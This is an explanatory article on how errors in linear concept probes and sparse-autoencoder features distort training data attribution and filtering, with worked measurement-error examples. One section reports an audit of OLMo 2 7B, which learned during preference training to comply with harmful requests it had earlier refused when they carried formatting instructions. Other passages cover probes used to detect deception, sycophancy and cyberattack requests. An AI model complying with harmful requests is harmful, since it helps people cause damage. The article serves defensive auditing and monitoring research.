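# How errors in concept probes affect training data attribution and data filtering

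## What is a concept probe, and how does it decide which training data to remove?

A concept probe is a small statistical model that estimates how much of some property a text has, using the internal numbers that a language model computes while reading the text. The property, or concept, can be sycophancy (flattering the user), toxicity, or anything else for which someone can supply examples. Researchers first used probes to find out what language models represent. More recently, auditors have used them to score every document in a model's training data. They treat the high-scoring documents as the likely source of an unwanted behaviour, delete them and retrain the model.

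A probe's scores contain errors, which can leave the audit's conclusion unchanged or shift it in either direction. The effect depends on the kind of error and on how the auditor uses the scores.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, with 30 or fewer in some models and 80 or more in others. Each layer produces a vector for every token, called an activation, which is usually several thousand numbers long. Early layers tend to capture low-level features of the text and later layers more abstract ones, according to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026). The paper used activations to detect environmental, social and governance content in sentences from company reports and news.

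Each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token's activation can serve as a rough summary of the whole text. An auditor who needs one vector per document can use that activation, average the activations of all the tokens, or take the largest value in each dimension across tokens. Averaging dilutes a signal that shows up in only a few tokens, and taking the maximum makes the result more sensitive to outliers. Hazenoot and colleagues got their best accuracy from the last token on environmental sentences and from the maximum on the other two topics.

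A linear probe turns this vector into a single number, the concept score. Write $h(x)$ for the activation of text $x$. The simplest recipe collects texts with the concept and texts without it, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts:

$$w = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = w^{\top} h(x)$$

The vector $w$ is the probe direction, and a text scores high when its activation lies far along that direction. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses both this difference-of-means probe and another standard method, logistic regression, to separate rhetorical questions from ones that ask for information. Logistic regression looks for the weights that best predict the labels, with larger penalties for confident mistakes. The two methods generally give different directions from the same examples, because a difference of means depends only on the centres of the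 two groups, while logistic regression fits the individual examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression can therefore separate the groups better when their centres are a poor guide to where they differ.

Probes of this kind take few resources to build and are often accurate. Hazenoot and colleagues worked with 2,000 expert-labelled sentences per topic and probes that combined readings from nearly all of a model's layers. The best probes correctly classified about 95 percent of environmental sentences and about 86 percent of governance sentences. With only 100 labelled sentences, a probe on one of the models reached 93 percent accuracy on the environmental topic.

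Those labels only record whether the concept is present, but auditors often want to know how much of it there is. To test whether scores reflect the amount, the same researchers built artificial ten-sentence paragraphs in which between zero and ten sentences carried the concept. Scores from activations averaged over tokens rose with the number of such sentences, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.93. This is encouraging, but the paragraphs were artificial, and there were no human-graded labels for the researchers' topics to check the size of the scores against.

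### Dictionary features

A linear probe needs someone to choose the concept in advance and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder needs neither. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list, the dictionary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two halves as

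$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $x$ now stands for the activation itself. The encoder produces a long list of numbers $f(x)$, most of them zero. The decoder uses those numbers as amounts, adds up the corresponding columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and gets back an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original activation. Training rewards a close reconstruction and charges for every non-zero entry. In this design each entry also has its own learned threshold, and any reading below the threshold becomes exactly zero. Each entry, with its direction, is a dictionary feature.

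The dictionary has more features than the activation has dimensions because language models seem to represent more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied the method to a very small language model, using a dictionary of more than 4,000 features for a layer of 512 neurons, according to Anthropic's summary. He et al. trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features on a small Qwen3 model, with a target of 80 or 160 active features per token.

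These features have no names at first. Researchers usually name one by showing a language model some texts on which the feature is high and some on which it is low, and asking what the high ones have in common, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position*. They then have a language model label new texts for the proposed concept and measure how well the labels agree with the feature's values. Peng and colleagues therefore distinguish a feature, which is a number the network computes, from a concept, which is a description in ordinary language. An auditor who deletes documents because the "flattery feature" is high on them is relying on that feature to match the concept of flattery.

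### Data attribution and the influence function

Data attribution is the attempt to estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. The direct way is to leave one example out, train again and compare, which for a dataset of 378,000 examples would take 378,000 training runs. The influence function, a tool from classical statistics, estimates the answer without retraining. It asks how the behaviour would change if a single example counted very slightly more in training. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give it in one line:

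$$I(z, \phi) = -\nabla_\theta\, \phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the loss on training example $z$, which measures how badly the trained model, with weights $\hat\theta$, predicts that example. The gradient of the loss is the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and the minus sign is there because training moves the weights the opposite way. $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss over the whole training set, and multiplying by its inverse converts the example's gradient into a shift of the weights. This shift is large in directions where the total loss is flat and small where it curves steeply. On the left, $\phi$ is any differentiable measure of the behaviour, such as the loss on a set of test answers, and its gradient converts the shift in weights into a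 change in behaviour. The result is the influence score, which is positive when counting $z$ more heavily in training would raise $\phi$.

The derivation assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which neural network losses do not have, and $H$ is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so practitioners approximate it. The formula also estimates the effect of reweighting documents slightly, whereas auditors usually want to know the effect of removing them. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) separates three changes to the data: removing a document, reweighting it slightly, and replacing the whole mixture. An estimate for one of these does not establish the effect of another, and the scores of many documents do not simply add up to the effect of the group. An auditor therefore cannot infer the effect of deleting a tenth of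 the dataset from the effects of tiny reweightings alone.

### One audit from start to finish

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri audited a real training run using typical steps. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an openly released language model whose developers also saved intermediate versions. Between two of those versions, the model went through preference training, in which it saw pairs of answers to a prompt, one accepted and one rejected, and learned to favour the accepted kind. Afterwards, it complied with certain harmful requests that it had earlier refused, if the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri wanted to find which of the 378,000 answer pairs had taught the model to do this.

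Another language model generated harmful requests with formatting instructions attached, and the researchers picked 150 that the earlier version of the model refused and the later version complied with. They ran both answers to each request through the earlier version, averaged the activations over tokens, and subtracted the refusal's vector from the compliant answer's. The average of the 150 differences became the probe direction. This is a difference-of-means probe, since averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector as subtracting the average for refusals from the average for compliant answers.

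Xiao and Aranguri then scored every training example. Each example was itself a pair of answers, so they subtracted the rejected answer's activation from the accepted answer's and took the cosine similarity between the result and the probe direction. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. The scores ran from about 0.59 down to −0.63. One of the highest-scoring examples was a request for a poem mocking a public figure's looks, where the accepted answer complied and the rejected one declined. In the lowest-scoring examples, the accepted answer declined and the rejected one complied.

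They then sorted the dataset by score, removed up to 30,000 of the highest-scoring examples, and repeated the preference training from the earlier version of the model. Finally, they measured how often the new model complied with 120 harmful requests taken from real conversations. Removing 30,000 examples made the compliance rate 63 percent lower than after training on the full dataset. Only this retraining check measures the effect of removal. The earlier steps identify examples that resemble the behaviour in activation space, which is not yet evidence that those examples caused it.

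Much of the probe's appeal is its low cost. Scoring the full dataset with the finished probe cost about $30 in computing. A gradient-based attribution method cost about $320, and using a commercial language model to judge every pair cost about $500.

Some other audits compute an influence score for each example instead of the similarity Goodfire used. Dictionary features can also replace the probe. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses them to choose which examples to train on, rather than which to remove.

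### Three uses of a probe

An audit can use a probe in three ways, which are easy to confuse because each produces a list of suspicious documents.

An auditor can use the concept score as the explanatory variable in a regression. The auditor has an outcome for each document or batch of documents, such as how much more sycophantic a model became after training on that batch, and fits a line that predicts the outcome from the score. In this example, the slope is the predicted increase in sycophancy per unit of concept score. Peng and colleagues describe the same approach with dictionary features in social science, where researchers look for concepts in news headlines that predict how many readers engage with them. The size of the score matters in a regression because the slope is stated in its units.

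A probe can also be the target of an influence calculation. In what Kowal and colleagues call Concept Influence, the auditor replaces $\phi$ with the probe's score on a test text and asks which training examples would raise that score if given more weight. The calculation uses the probe once, as a direction. It never scores the training documents with the probe, and instead represents them by the gradients of their loss.

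In Goodfire's audit, the probe ranked documents for removal. Only the order of the scores matters for this, and in practice only the order near the cut-off, because swapping two documents far above it doesn't change which documents are removed.

### Kinds of error

The statistics of measurement error starts from a simple equation:

$$\text{score} = \text{true concept} + \text{error}$$

Epidemiologists developed much of the theory of measurement error for problems such as diet, where the true value is a person's usual fibre intake and the score is what they wrote in a food diary. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (Keogh and White, 2014) sorts errors by what they depend on, and its categories also apply to concept scores. The examples below are invented and use a sycophancy probe.

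Random error averages to zero and is unrelated to the true concept or the outcome. For example, two documents may flatter the reader equally, but one scores slightly higher because its last word happens to shift the activation along the probe direction.

A constant error shifts every score by the same amount. For example, if a probe's makers set its zero point using news articles, but the training data consists of chat transcripts, every transcript might score 0.2 too high.

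Concept-correlated error grows or shrinks with the strength of the concept. For example, a probe built from only mildly flattering examples can score mild flattery about right but heavy flattery too low.

Error is differential if it still depends on the outcome once the true concept is known. The standard example in medicine is recall bias, where patients who have fallen ill remember their past diet differently from healthy people who ate the same things. Suppose the flattering examples used to build a probe were full of exclamation marks, so the probe partly measures exclamation marks. Suppose also that training on exclamation marks makes a model write effusively, and that the auditor's test counts effusive writing as sycophancy. Then, among equally flattering documents, those the probe scores too high have more effect on the outcome. Keogh and White warn that this kind of error can bias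 an estimate in any direction.

The same probe error has different effects depending on how the scores are used. If every score is 0.2 too high, a regression's intercept absorbs the shift and its slope doesn't change. The shift also drops out of an influence calculation, because the gradient of a constant is zero. A ranking keeps its order, so an auditor who removes the top 30,000 documents removes the same ones as before, but an auditor who removes everything above a fixed score removes more. Random error pulls a regression slope toward zero and moves documents across the cut-off of a ranking. Random error in the training documents' scores doesn't affect an influence calculation, which doesn't use those scores, but an error in the probe direction affects every document's influence score.

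### A running example

Suppose that a dataset holds 100,000 documents and that 1,000 of them carry the concept. A probe with a fixed threshold flags 90 percent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. These figures are invented but plausible. The probe classifies about 95 percent of documents correctly, which matches the accuracy of the best environmental probe of Hazenoot and colleagues. Unwanted concepts also tend to be rare. Kowal and colleagues cite a count in which 2 to 3 percent of the entries in OpenAssistant, a public collection of assistant conversations, are toxic.

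A yes-or-no flag always has some concept-correlated error, because it can only err upward on documents without the concept and downward on documents with it. The two percentages don't determine whether the error is also differential. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* defines misclassification as non-differential when its probability is the same for cases and non-cases. In the example, this would require the 90 percent and the 5 percent to hold equally among documents that push the model toward the behaviour and among documents that do not.

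## Why do linear probes point in the wrong direction?

A probe direction is an estimate from a finite set of example texts, so refitting the probe on new examples of the same kind would give a somewhat different vector. The difference between an estimated vector and the one that unlimited examples would give is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. Other errors come from the kind of texts used as examples or from what the fitting method optimizes, and adding more examples of the same kind doesn't remove them.

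### Sampling error

Take a difference-of-means probe with $n$ examples in each class. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the class means, with length $D$, and suppose that activations scatter around their class mean with the same variance $s^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. An average of $n$ activations then has variance $s^2/n$ in each dimension, and subtracting one average from another adds the two variances. The probe direction is

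$$w = \delta + e, \qquad \text{where } e \text{ has variance } 2s^2/n \text{ in every dimension.}$$

The cosine between $w$ and $\delta$ is the part of $w$ that lies along $\delta$, divided by the length of $w$. The part along $\delta$ is about $D$, because the error is small in any single direction. The length, however, collects error from all $d$ dimensions, so $\|w\|^2 \approx D^2 + 2ds^2/n$. This gives

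$$\cos^2\theta \approx \frac{D^2}{D^2 + 2ds^2/n}.$$

Suppose $d = 4096$, $s = 1$ and $D = 4$. With 100 examples per class, the true difference contributes 16 to the squared length and the noise contributes 82, so the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about 0.40. With 1,000 examples per class, the noise contributes 8.2 and the cosine rises to 0.81, an angle of about 36 degrees.

Such a probe can still detect the concept very well. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). If the noise is normal and equal in every direction, the mean scores of the two groups differ by $D\cos\theta$, and the AUROC is $\Phi(D\cos\theta / \sqrt{2}s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

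| Examples per class | Cosine with the true direction | Angle | AUROC on new texts | Cosine between two independent probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 66° | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 36° | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 13° | 0.997 | 0.95 |

A tilt of 36 degrees only reduces the separation between the groups from 4 standard deviations to about 3.3, so their scores still hardly overlap. An auditor who sees an AUROC of 0.99 therefore learns very little about the angle.

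The last column is the square of the second because two independent probes share only $\delta$. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) derives the matching formula for two halves of one dataset, and simulations agreed with it to within 0.0015.

Sampling error also makes the vector too long. In the example, the true difference has length 4, but the estimated difference has length 9.9 with 100 examples and 4.9 with 1,000. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a result consistent with this for steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. As the number of contrasting examples used to build the vectors grew, the raw difference between the classes shrank and the steering improved.

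A separation of 4 is much too low an estimate for an obvious contrast. Varshney compared harmful requests with ordinary instructions in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with 1,536 dimensions, and found separations between 33 and 61 in the same units. With Varshney's 256 examples per class, the formula gives an error of only three to six degrees for those values. But the two sets of prompts came from different public collections and presumably differ in wording and topic as well as harm, and all of these differences count towards the separation. A subtle concept, with examples matched on everything else, will have a smaller separation.

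*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) tested how well sentiment directions reproduce, using pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. The study repeatedly split the topics in half, computed a direction from the roughly 30 pairs in each half, and compared the two. Across four models, the average cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 in English and from 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. If the errors in the two halves are independent, the square-root rule above implies that a cosine of 0.87 corresponds to a direction about 21 degrees from the one that unlimited pairs would give, and a cosine of 0.10 to one about 71 degrees away. At the layer with the lowest agreement, a logistic probe still classified 62.5 percent of Yoruba messages correctly, which is above chance but well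 short of the near-perfect detection in the calculation.

The same researchers found that difference-of-means directions were steadier than logistic regression weights from the same halves in all 23 comparisons.

### When the noise is unequal

Real activations don't have equal variance in every dimension. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) measured the variances in models of one to four layers and found them strongly unequal. The formula for the angle survives with a small change. Write $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ for the covariance matrices of the two classes, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ for the trace, which adds up the variances over all dimensions:

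$$\cos^2\theta \approx \frac{D^2}{D^2 + \left[\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_-)\right]/n}.$$

The angle $\theta$ depends on the variance only through its total. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the ratio $R$ of $D^2$ to the sum of the two traces as a signal-to-noise measure for steering vectors. Since $\cos^2\theta \approx nR/(1+nR)$, an auditor needs $n$ to be several times $1/R$, which is 512 in the example, to estimate the direction accurately.

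How well a probe detects a concept depends on which dimensions carry the variance. Suppose the total variance stays the same, but 41 of the 4,096 dimensions carry half of it and the concept lies among the low-variance dimensions. With 1,000 examples per class, the cosine is still about 0.81. But the probe's error is now concentrated in the high-variance dimensions, which add noise to every document's score, and the AUROC drops from 0.99 to about 0.78. Neither the angle nor detection performance therefore determines the other. Concentrating the noise in a few dimensions also makes the angle vary more from one sample to the next.

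If the classes also differ in size, the noise term for equal variances becomes $ds^2(1/n_+ + 1/n_-)$. Ordinary text is easy to get, so probe makers often have many negatives and few positives. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied this case for concept activation vectors, the term for probe directions in research on image models. They held the concept examples fixed and proved that, for logistic regression and difference of means, the variance due to the random comparison examples falls as one over their number. Experiments on images, tables, text and mixed data agreed with the proof. Adding comparison examples doesn't reduce the error from the concept examples, so starting from equal classes, even an unlimited supply of negatives removes only half of the noise variance.

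### Spurious features

A direction can be reproducible and still be wrong. Said and colleagues found an example in one model reading Yoruba, with activations averaged over tokens. At one layer, the sentiment directions from separate topics agreed with a cosine of 0.94, but the sentiment direction also had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction that separated long messages from short ones. They excluded the layer because this overlap exceeded a limit they had set in advance.

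A difference of means includes anything that differs on average between the two groups of examples. In the earlier sycophancy probe, the flattering examples were full of exclamation marks. Suppose that flattery separates the groups by 4 standard deviations and exclamation marks separate them by 3 in a perpendicular direction. The difference of means then has length 5 and points 37 degrees away from flattery. Sampling error at 1,000 examples causes nearly the same tilt, but even a million examples would not reduce the tilt caused by exclamation marks. On held-out texts from the same source, this probe looks better than a clean one because it separates the groups by 5 standard deviations instead of 4. In real training documents, where exclamation marks and flattery may be unrelated, flattery moves the score by 3.2 and exclamation marks alone move it by 1.8.

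One might expect a classifier to leave the spurious feature alone when the concept's own features already suffice. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that it need not. Their Lemma 3.1 concerns a max-margin probe, which is a linear classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. They gave the probe favourable conditions:

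- The activations are fixed, centred on zero, and neatly divided into features that the concept causes and other features.
- The concept's own features separate the two classes perfectly.
- The other features also separate the classes, but only among the margin points, the examples closest to the boundary of the clean probe that ignores those features.

Under these assumptions, the max-margin probe always gives some weight to the other features. The proof tilts the clean probe slightly. This moves the boundary away from all the margin points at once, and if the tilt is small enough, no other example comes too close. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the clean probe, so the clean probe can't be the one that training with a max-margin objective selects.

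Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem in two dimensions, with gender as the concept and profession as the other feature. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first coordinate is the gender feature and the second is the profession feature, with two women at (1, 1) and (3, −1) and two men at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The gender feature alone classifies everyone correctly, with the nearest person at distance 1 from the boundary. A probe that weights gender and profession equally also classifies everyone correctly, but everyone is 1.41 from its boundary. The max-margin probe maximizes the distance to the nearest person, so it uses the equal weighting, which points 45 degrees away from the gender direction.

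In this small dataset, profession doesn't predict gender overall, since the women and men have the same average profession value. Profession correlates with gender only among the two people nearest the boundary. A difference of means would get the direction exactly right here because it depends only on the averages.

In the same picture, using the slanted probe to remove gender from the activations, by deleting the component along the probe direction, also changes the profession values. A woman at (3, 1) moves to (1, −1), and a man at (−3, 1) moves to (−2, 2). They started with the same profession value, but a profession classifier that had ignored gender now puts them on opposite sides. In experiments on synthetic and real text, Kumar and colleagues found that this kind of removal deleted more of the useful features as those features became more correlated with the concept, until the main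 classifier did no better than chance.

The lemma also covers logistic regression trained on separable data for long enough without a penalty on large weights, because it converges to the max-margin solution. A few hundred texts in several thousand dimensions are almost always separable, but most probe makers add a penalty or stop training early. The lemma also establishes only that the spurious weight is not zero. The weight may be tiny, and its size in a given probe has to be measured.

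### Filter and pattern

Even with unlimited examples and no spurious correlation, the weights that classify best can differ from the direction in which the concept varies. Brain researchers ran into this problem earlier, when they read classifier weights as maps of where a mental process takes place. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish between a filter, which is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, and a pattern, which is how strongly the signal appears in each measurement channel.

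In the simplest example, one channel records the signal plus a strong disturbance, such as a heartbeat, and a second channel records only the disturbance. The best filter subtracts the second channel from the first, so it gives both channels weights of equal size, even though the second contains none of the signal and its entry in the pattern is therefore zero.

Another of their examples has numbers. Two classes have means at (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the classes differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The optimal filter for such data is

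$$w_{\text{filter}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the noise covariance, and here it points along (1, 2). The channel without any class information gets twice the weight of the other, and the filter lies 63 degrees from the pattern. It is still the better detector. Its output correlates with the class label at 0.92, against 0.83 for the first channel alone.

Multiplying a filter $w$ by the covariance of the data converts it back into a pattern, $a \propto \Sigma_x w$. The two vectors point in the same direction when the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but activations don't meet these conditions.

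In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied the distinction to concept activation vectors and showed that, with yes-or-no labels, the pattern is the difference of means. They inserted known concepts, such as a printed timestamp, into medical images and found the true direction by comparing each image with and without the concept. In every convolutional layer they examined, classifier weights separated the classes better, but the difference of means aligned better with the true direction. These experiments used image models and artificial concepts. Said and colleagues' stability result suggests the same for text, although a reproducible direction is not necessarily correct.

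Whether the filter or the pattern is the better vector depends on the use. A filter works well for scoring documents as long as the noise in them has the same correlations as the noise in the probe's examples. If the heartbeat disappears from one channel, subtracting the other channel from it only adds noise. An influence calculation uses the vector itself as its target, so choosing the filter or the pattern changes what the calculation measures.

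The direction a probe uses to read a concept may also differ from the direction that affects the model's output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) traced which internal features of Gemma-2-2B contribute to a toxicity probe and which contribute to the choice of the next token. Switching off the features that contributed only to the probe cut the average toxicity score from 103 to 41 and never changed the token. The token changed every time when the features that contributed only to it were switched off, but the score barely moved. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where switching off the probe's features changed the token in a quarter of cases. A single next token is a narrow measure of behaviour, but these results suggest that a model may not act on a concept even when a probe can read it.

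### The texts a probe learns from

Probe makers often use contrast pairs, which are two texts meant to differ only in the concept. Subtracting one text's activations from the other's cancels whatever the texts share, which removes the topic as a possible spurious feature and reduces noise. Goodfire's 150 pairs had this advantage because both answers in each pair responded to the same request. But any other consistent difference within the pairs remains. If a language model writes the flattering version of every answer a little longer, the probe will measure length too.

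Label errors also affect the probe's direction, and a growing share of them come from language models, which now do much of the labelling. Random mistakes are fairly harmless to the direction. If a labeller gets a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each class wrong at random, the expected difference of means is multiplied by $1 - 2\varepsilon$ and its direction doesn't change. Sampling error is then larger relative to this difference, so with 10 percent of labels wrong, the angle in the 1,000-example case grows from 36 to about 42 degrees. Systematic mistakes are worse. If a labeller mistakes politeness for sycophancy, the probe will partly detect politeness, and a test set with labels from the same source will not reveal the error.

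The way a probe turns a document into one vector can also cause errors. A synthetic example may be 100 tokens long and flattering throughout. In a 5,000-token document, the same 100 tokens move an average over tokens by one-fiftieth as much. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing probe designs for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks struggled when inputs went from short to long. New designs handled the length, but generalising broadly also required varied training data. Averaging can also hurt the direction itself. Said and colleagues got more reproducible directions from the last token than from the average for all four models in English and Hausa.

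The wording and origin of the text also affect a probe's direction. Said and colleagues compared sentiment directions from natively written Hausa and Yoruba messages with directions from translated ones. The median cosine was 0.34 for human translations and 0.40 for machine translations. Sampling error explains part of this low similarity, since the directions from human translations also agreed poorly with one another. More generally, Varshney points out that a cosine between two estimated directions should be compared with the cosine expected between two estimates of the same direction.

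### Tests on new kinds of text

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) is the largest test here of how synthetic training texts affect probes. It covers three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations, with 10 to 590 per probe. The main probes use activations from one layer of Gemma-3-27B-IT. The tests used 14 collections with a total of 6,462 conversations.

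Probes trained on texts from the test collections themselves had an average AUROC of about 0.98 for every concept, so the activations contained the necessary information. Probes trained on 590 synthetic conversations, generated from a prompt that described only the concept, averaged 0.88 for high-stakes situations, 0.89 for harmful replies and 0.71 for instruction-following. A prompt that also described the kinds of test conversation raised the instruction-following average to 0.84. Adding more data of the same sort did not reliably help. With one of the four generators, the instruction-following probe fell from 0.78 to 0.71 as the training set grew from 80 to 590 conversations.

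How well probes transferred between kinds of conversation depended on the concept. Checkervarty trained probes on real conversations of one kind and tested them on the other kinds. The median AUROC was 0.87 for high-stakes situations, 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.59 for instruction-following, which is not much better than guessing. An auditor whose concept transfers as poorly as instruction-following needs examples of every kind of document in the training data, because a good score on one kind is no evidence about the rest. The high-stakes figures may also slightly overstate how well the probes work, because the test sets left out situations with middling ratings, which are common in real training data.

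Sycophancy may well be a difficult concept in this sense. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) found that five sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters. Probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between clusters.

They propose restricting the probe's input. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions in the role of characters such as a flatterer, a yes-man, a critic and a sceptic, and averaged the activations for each character. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the characters differed most. A probe given only a document's position along the first three directions can pick up little sampling error and few incidental features of one dataset. Across five deception and five sycophancy datasets, such probes beat ordinary ones on most pairs of different training and test datasets. The largest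 gains came where ordinary probes transferred worst, including between the two sycophancy clusters. Some probes lost accuracy on the dataset they had trained on. The results held on a model with 8 billion parameters, although both models are small by current standards. The method also depends on the choice of characters, since a form of sycophancy that none of them displays may lie outside the three directions.

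There is good evidence that a few positive examples can be enough for detection, although the findings above suggest that probes need many examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to recognise spam emails in Gemma-2-9b and dishonest answers in Llama-3.3-70B. With one to ten positives, using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) instead of an equal number of negatives raised the AUROC of the five best kinds of probe by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, this advantage nearly disappeared.

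Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra positives based on the real ones. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to fit the style of the generated text. The larger set of negatives helped less on a new kind of text, SMS spam. With one to ten positives, it raised AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered the share of spam caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate by 3 percentage points. They note that spam is an easy concept for a modern model, and they kept only examples that the model itself classified correctly.

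None of these tests measured whether the probe's direction was right, and sampling error could make it quite wrong. For example, with 10 positive examples, 1,750 negatives, equal noise in each of 4,096 dimensions, and a true separation of about 7 standard deviations between the classes, the probe would reach an AUROC of 0.95 while pointing 71 degrees away from the concept.

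## How do dictionary features fail as measurements?

A dictionary feature is trained without hand-picked example texts, so badly matched examples can't bias it the way they bias a linear probe. In effect, the feature is a linear probe with a cut-off, whose weights are trained to reconstruct activations. A direction that matches a human concept often helps with this, but training includes no check for a match, so someone has to work out afterwards what the feature measures.

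### Names

A feature's name is a second source of error, because a language model writes it after reading a few texts. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) named features that describe how two answers to a prompt differ. For each feature, GPT-5 read five pairs of answers with large values of the feature and wrote a short description. A smaller model then read 300 other pairs and marked which answer fitted the description better. The researchers kept a feature only if these marks correlated with its values, after a correction for testing many features.

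This filter is sensible but lenient. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which accounts for only 3 percent of the variation in the feature's values. The test also used only pairs on which the feature was not zero, so it couldn't detect cases where an answer fits the description but the feature is zero.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored descriptions of about 32,000 features per dictionary, using 100 passages on which each feature fired and 100 on which it didn't. The descriptions averaged 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a quarter scored below 0.62. A readable description is weak evidence by itself, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) notes that automatic naming can produce plausible descriptions even in random settings.

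A feature with the wrong label can still look reliable. For example, a "flattery" feature that really responds to exclamation marks gives the same document the same score every time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for features that separate phrases containing "living room" from other phrases. One of the top eight had a label about objects and materials in scientific experiments. When they kept only the feature with the most relevant label of the eight, the AUROC on altered texts rose by 0.024. The same pruning raised it by 0.052 on a second task, but a third task seemed to need all eight features. The labels gave some indication of which features to trust, but not enough to prune by them automatically.

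### Absorption

A correctly named feature can still miss particular cases of its concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied the first letters of words because a program can check the right answer. In one dictionary for the model Gemma-2-2B, a feature detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect.) The feature stayed at zero on "short", where a feature for that particular word fired instead. The "short" feature pointed only slightly toward "starts with S", but its value was about five times as large, so it supplied about as much of the S direction as the main feature normally did. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

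The penalty on non-zero entries explains why a "starts with S" feature can fail to fire on "short". Let $g$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for everything else specific to "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The activation for "short" is $g + s$. A dictionary with separate features for $g$ and $s$ needs two non-zero entries to rebuild it, while a dictionary with a feature along $g + s$ needs one and rebuilds it equally well. Some autoencoders penalize the sum of the values instead of their number, and that penalty also falls, from 2 to 1.41. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature stopped firing wherever the specific one was present.

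Absorption produces false negatives that cluster. In the running example, a probe misses 100 of the 1,000 documents with the concept. If it misses them at random, they resemble the other 900. But a flattery feature might miss all the flattery of users' code because a "praise for code" feature has absorbed it. An auditor who uses the flattery feature to decide which documents to delete then keeps the ones that teach the model to flatter programmers. The error is also differential if flattery of code has a larger or smaller effect on the outcome than other flattery does.

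Chanin and colleagues counted a case of absorption when a linear probe detected the letter, no feature for that letter fired, and one other feature clearly supplied the letter to the model. They found absorption in all the hundreds of dictionaries they tested, with more in larger and sparser ones. They think their count is too low because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed concept or the main feature fires weakly.

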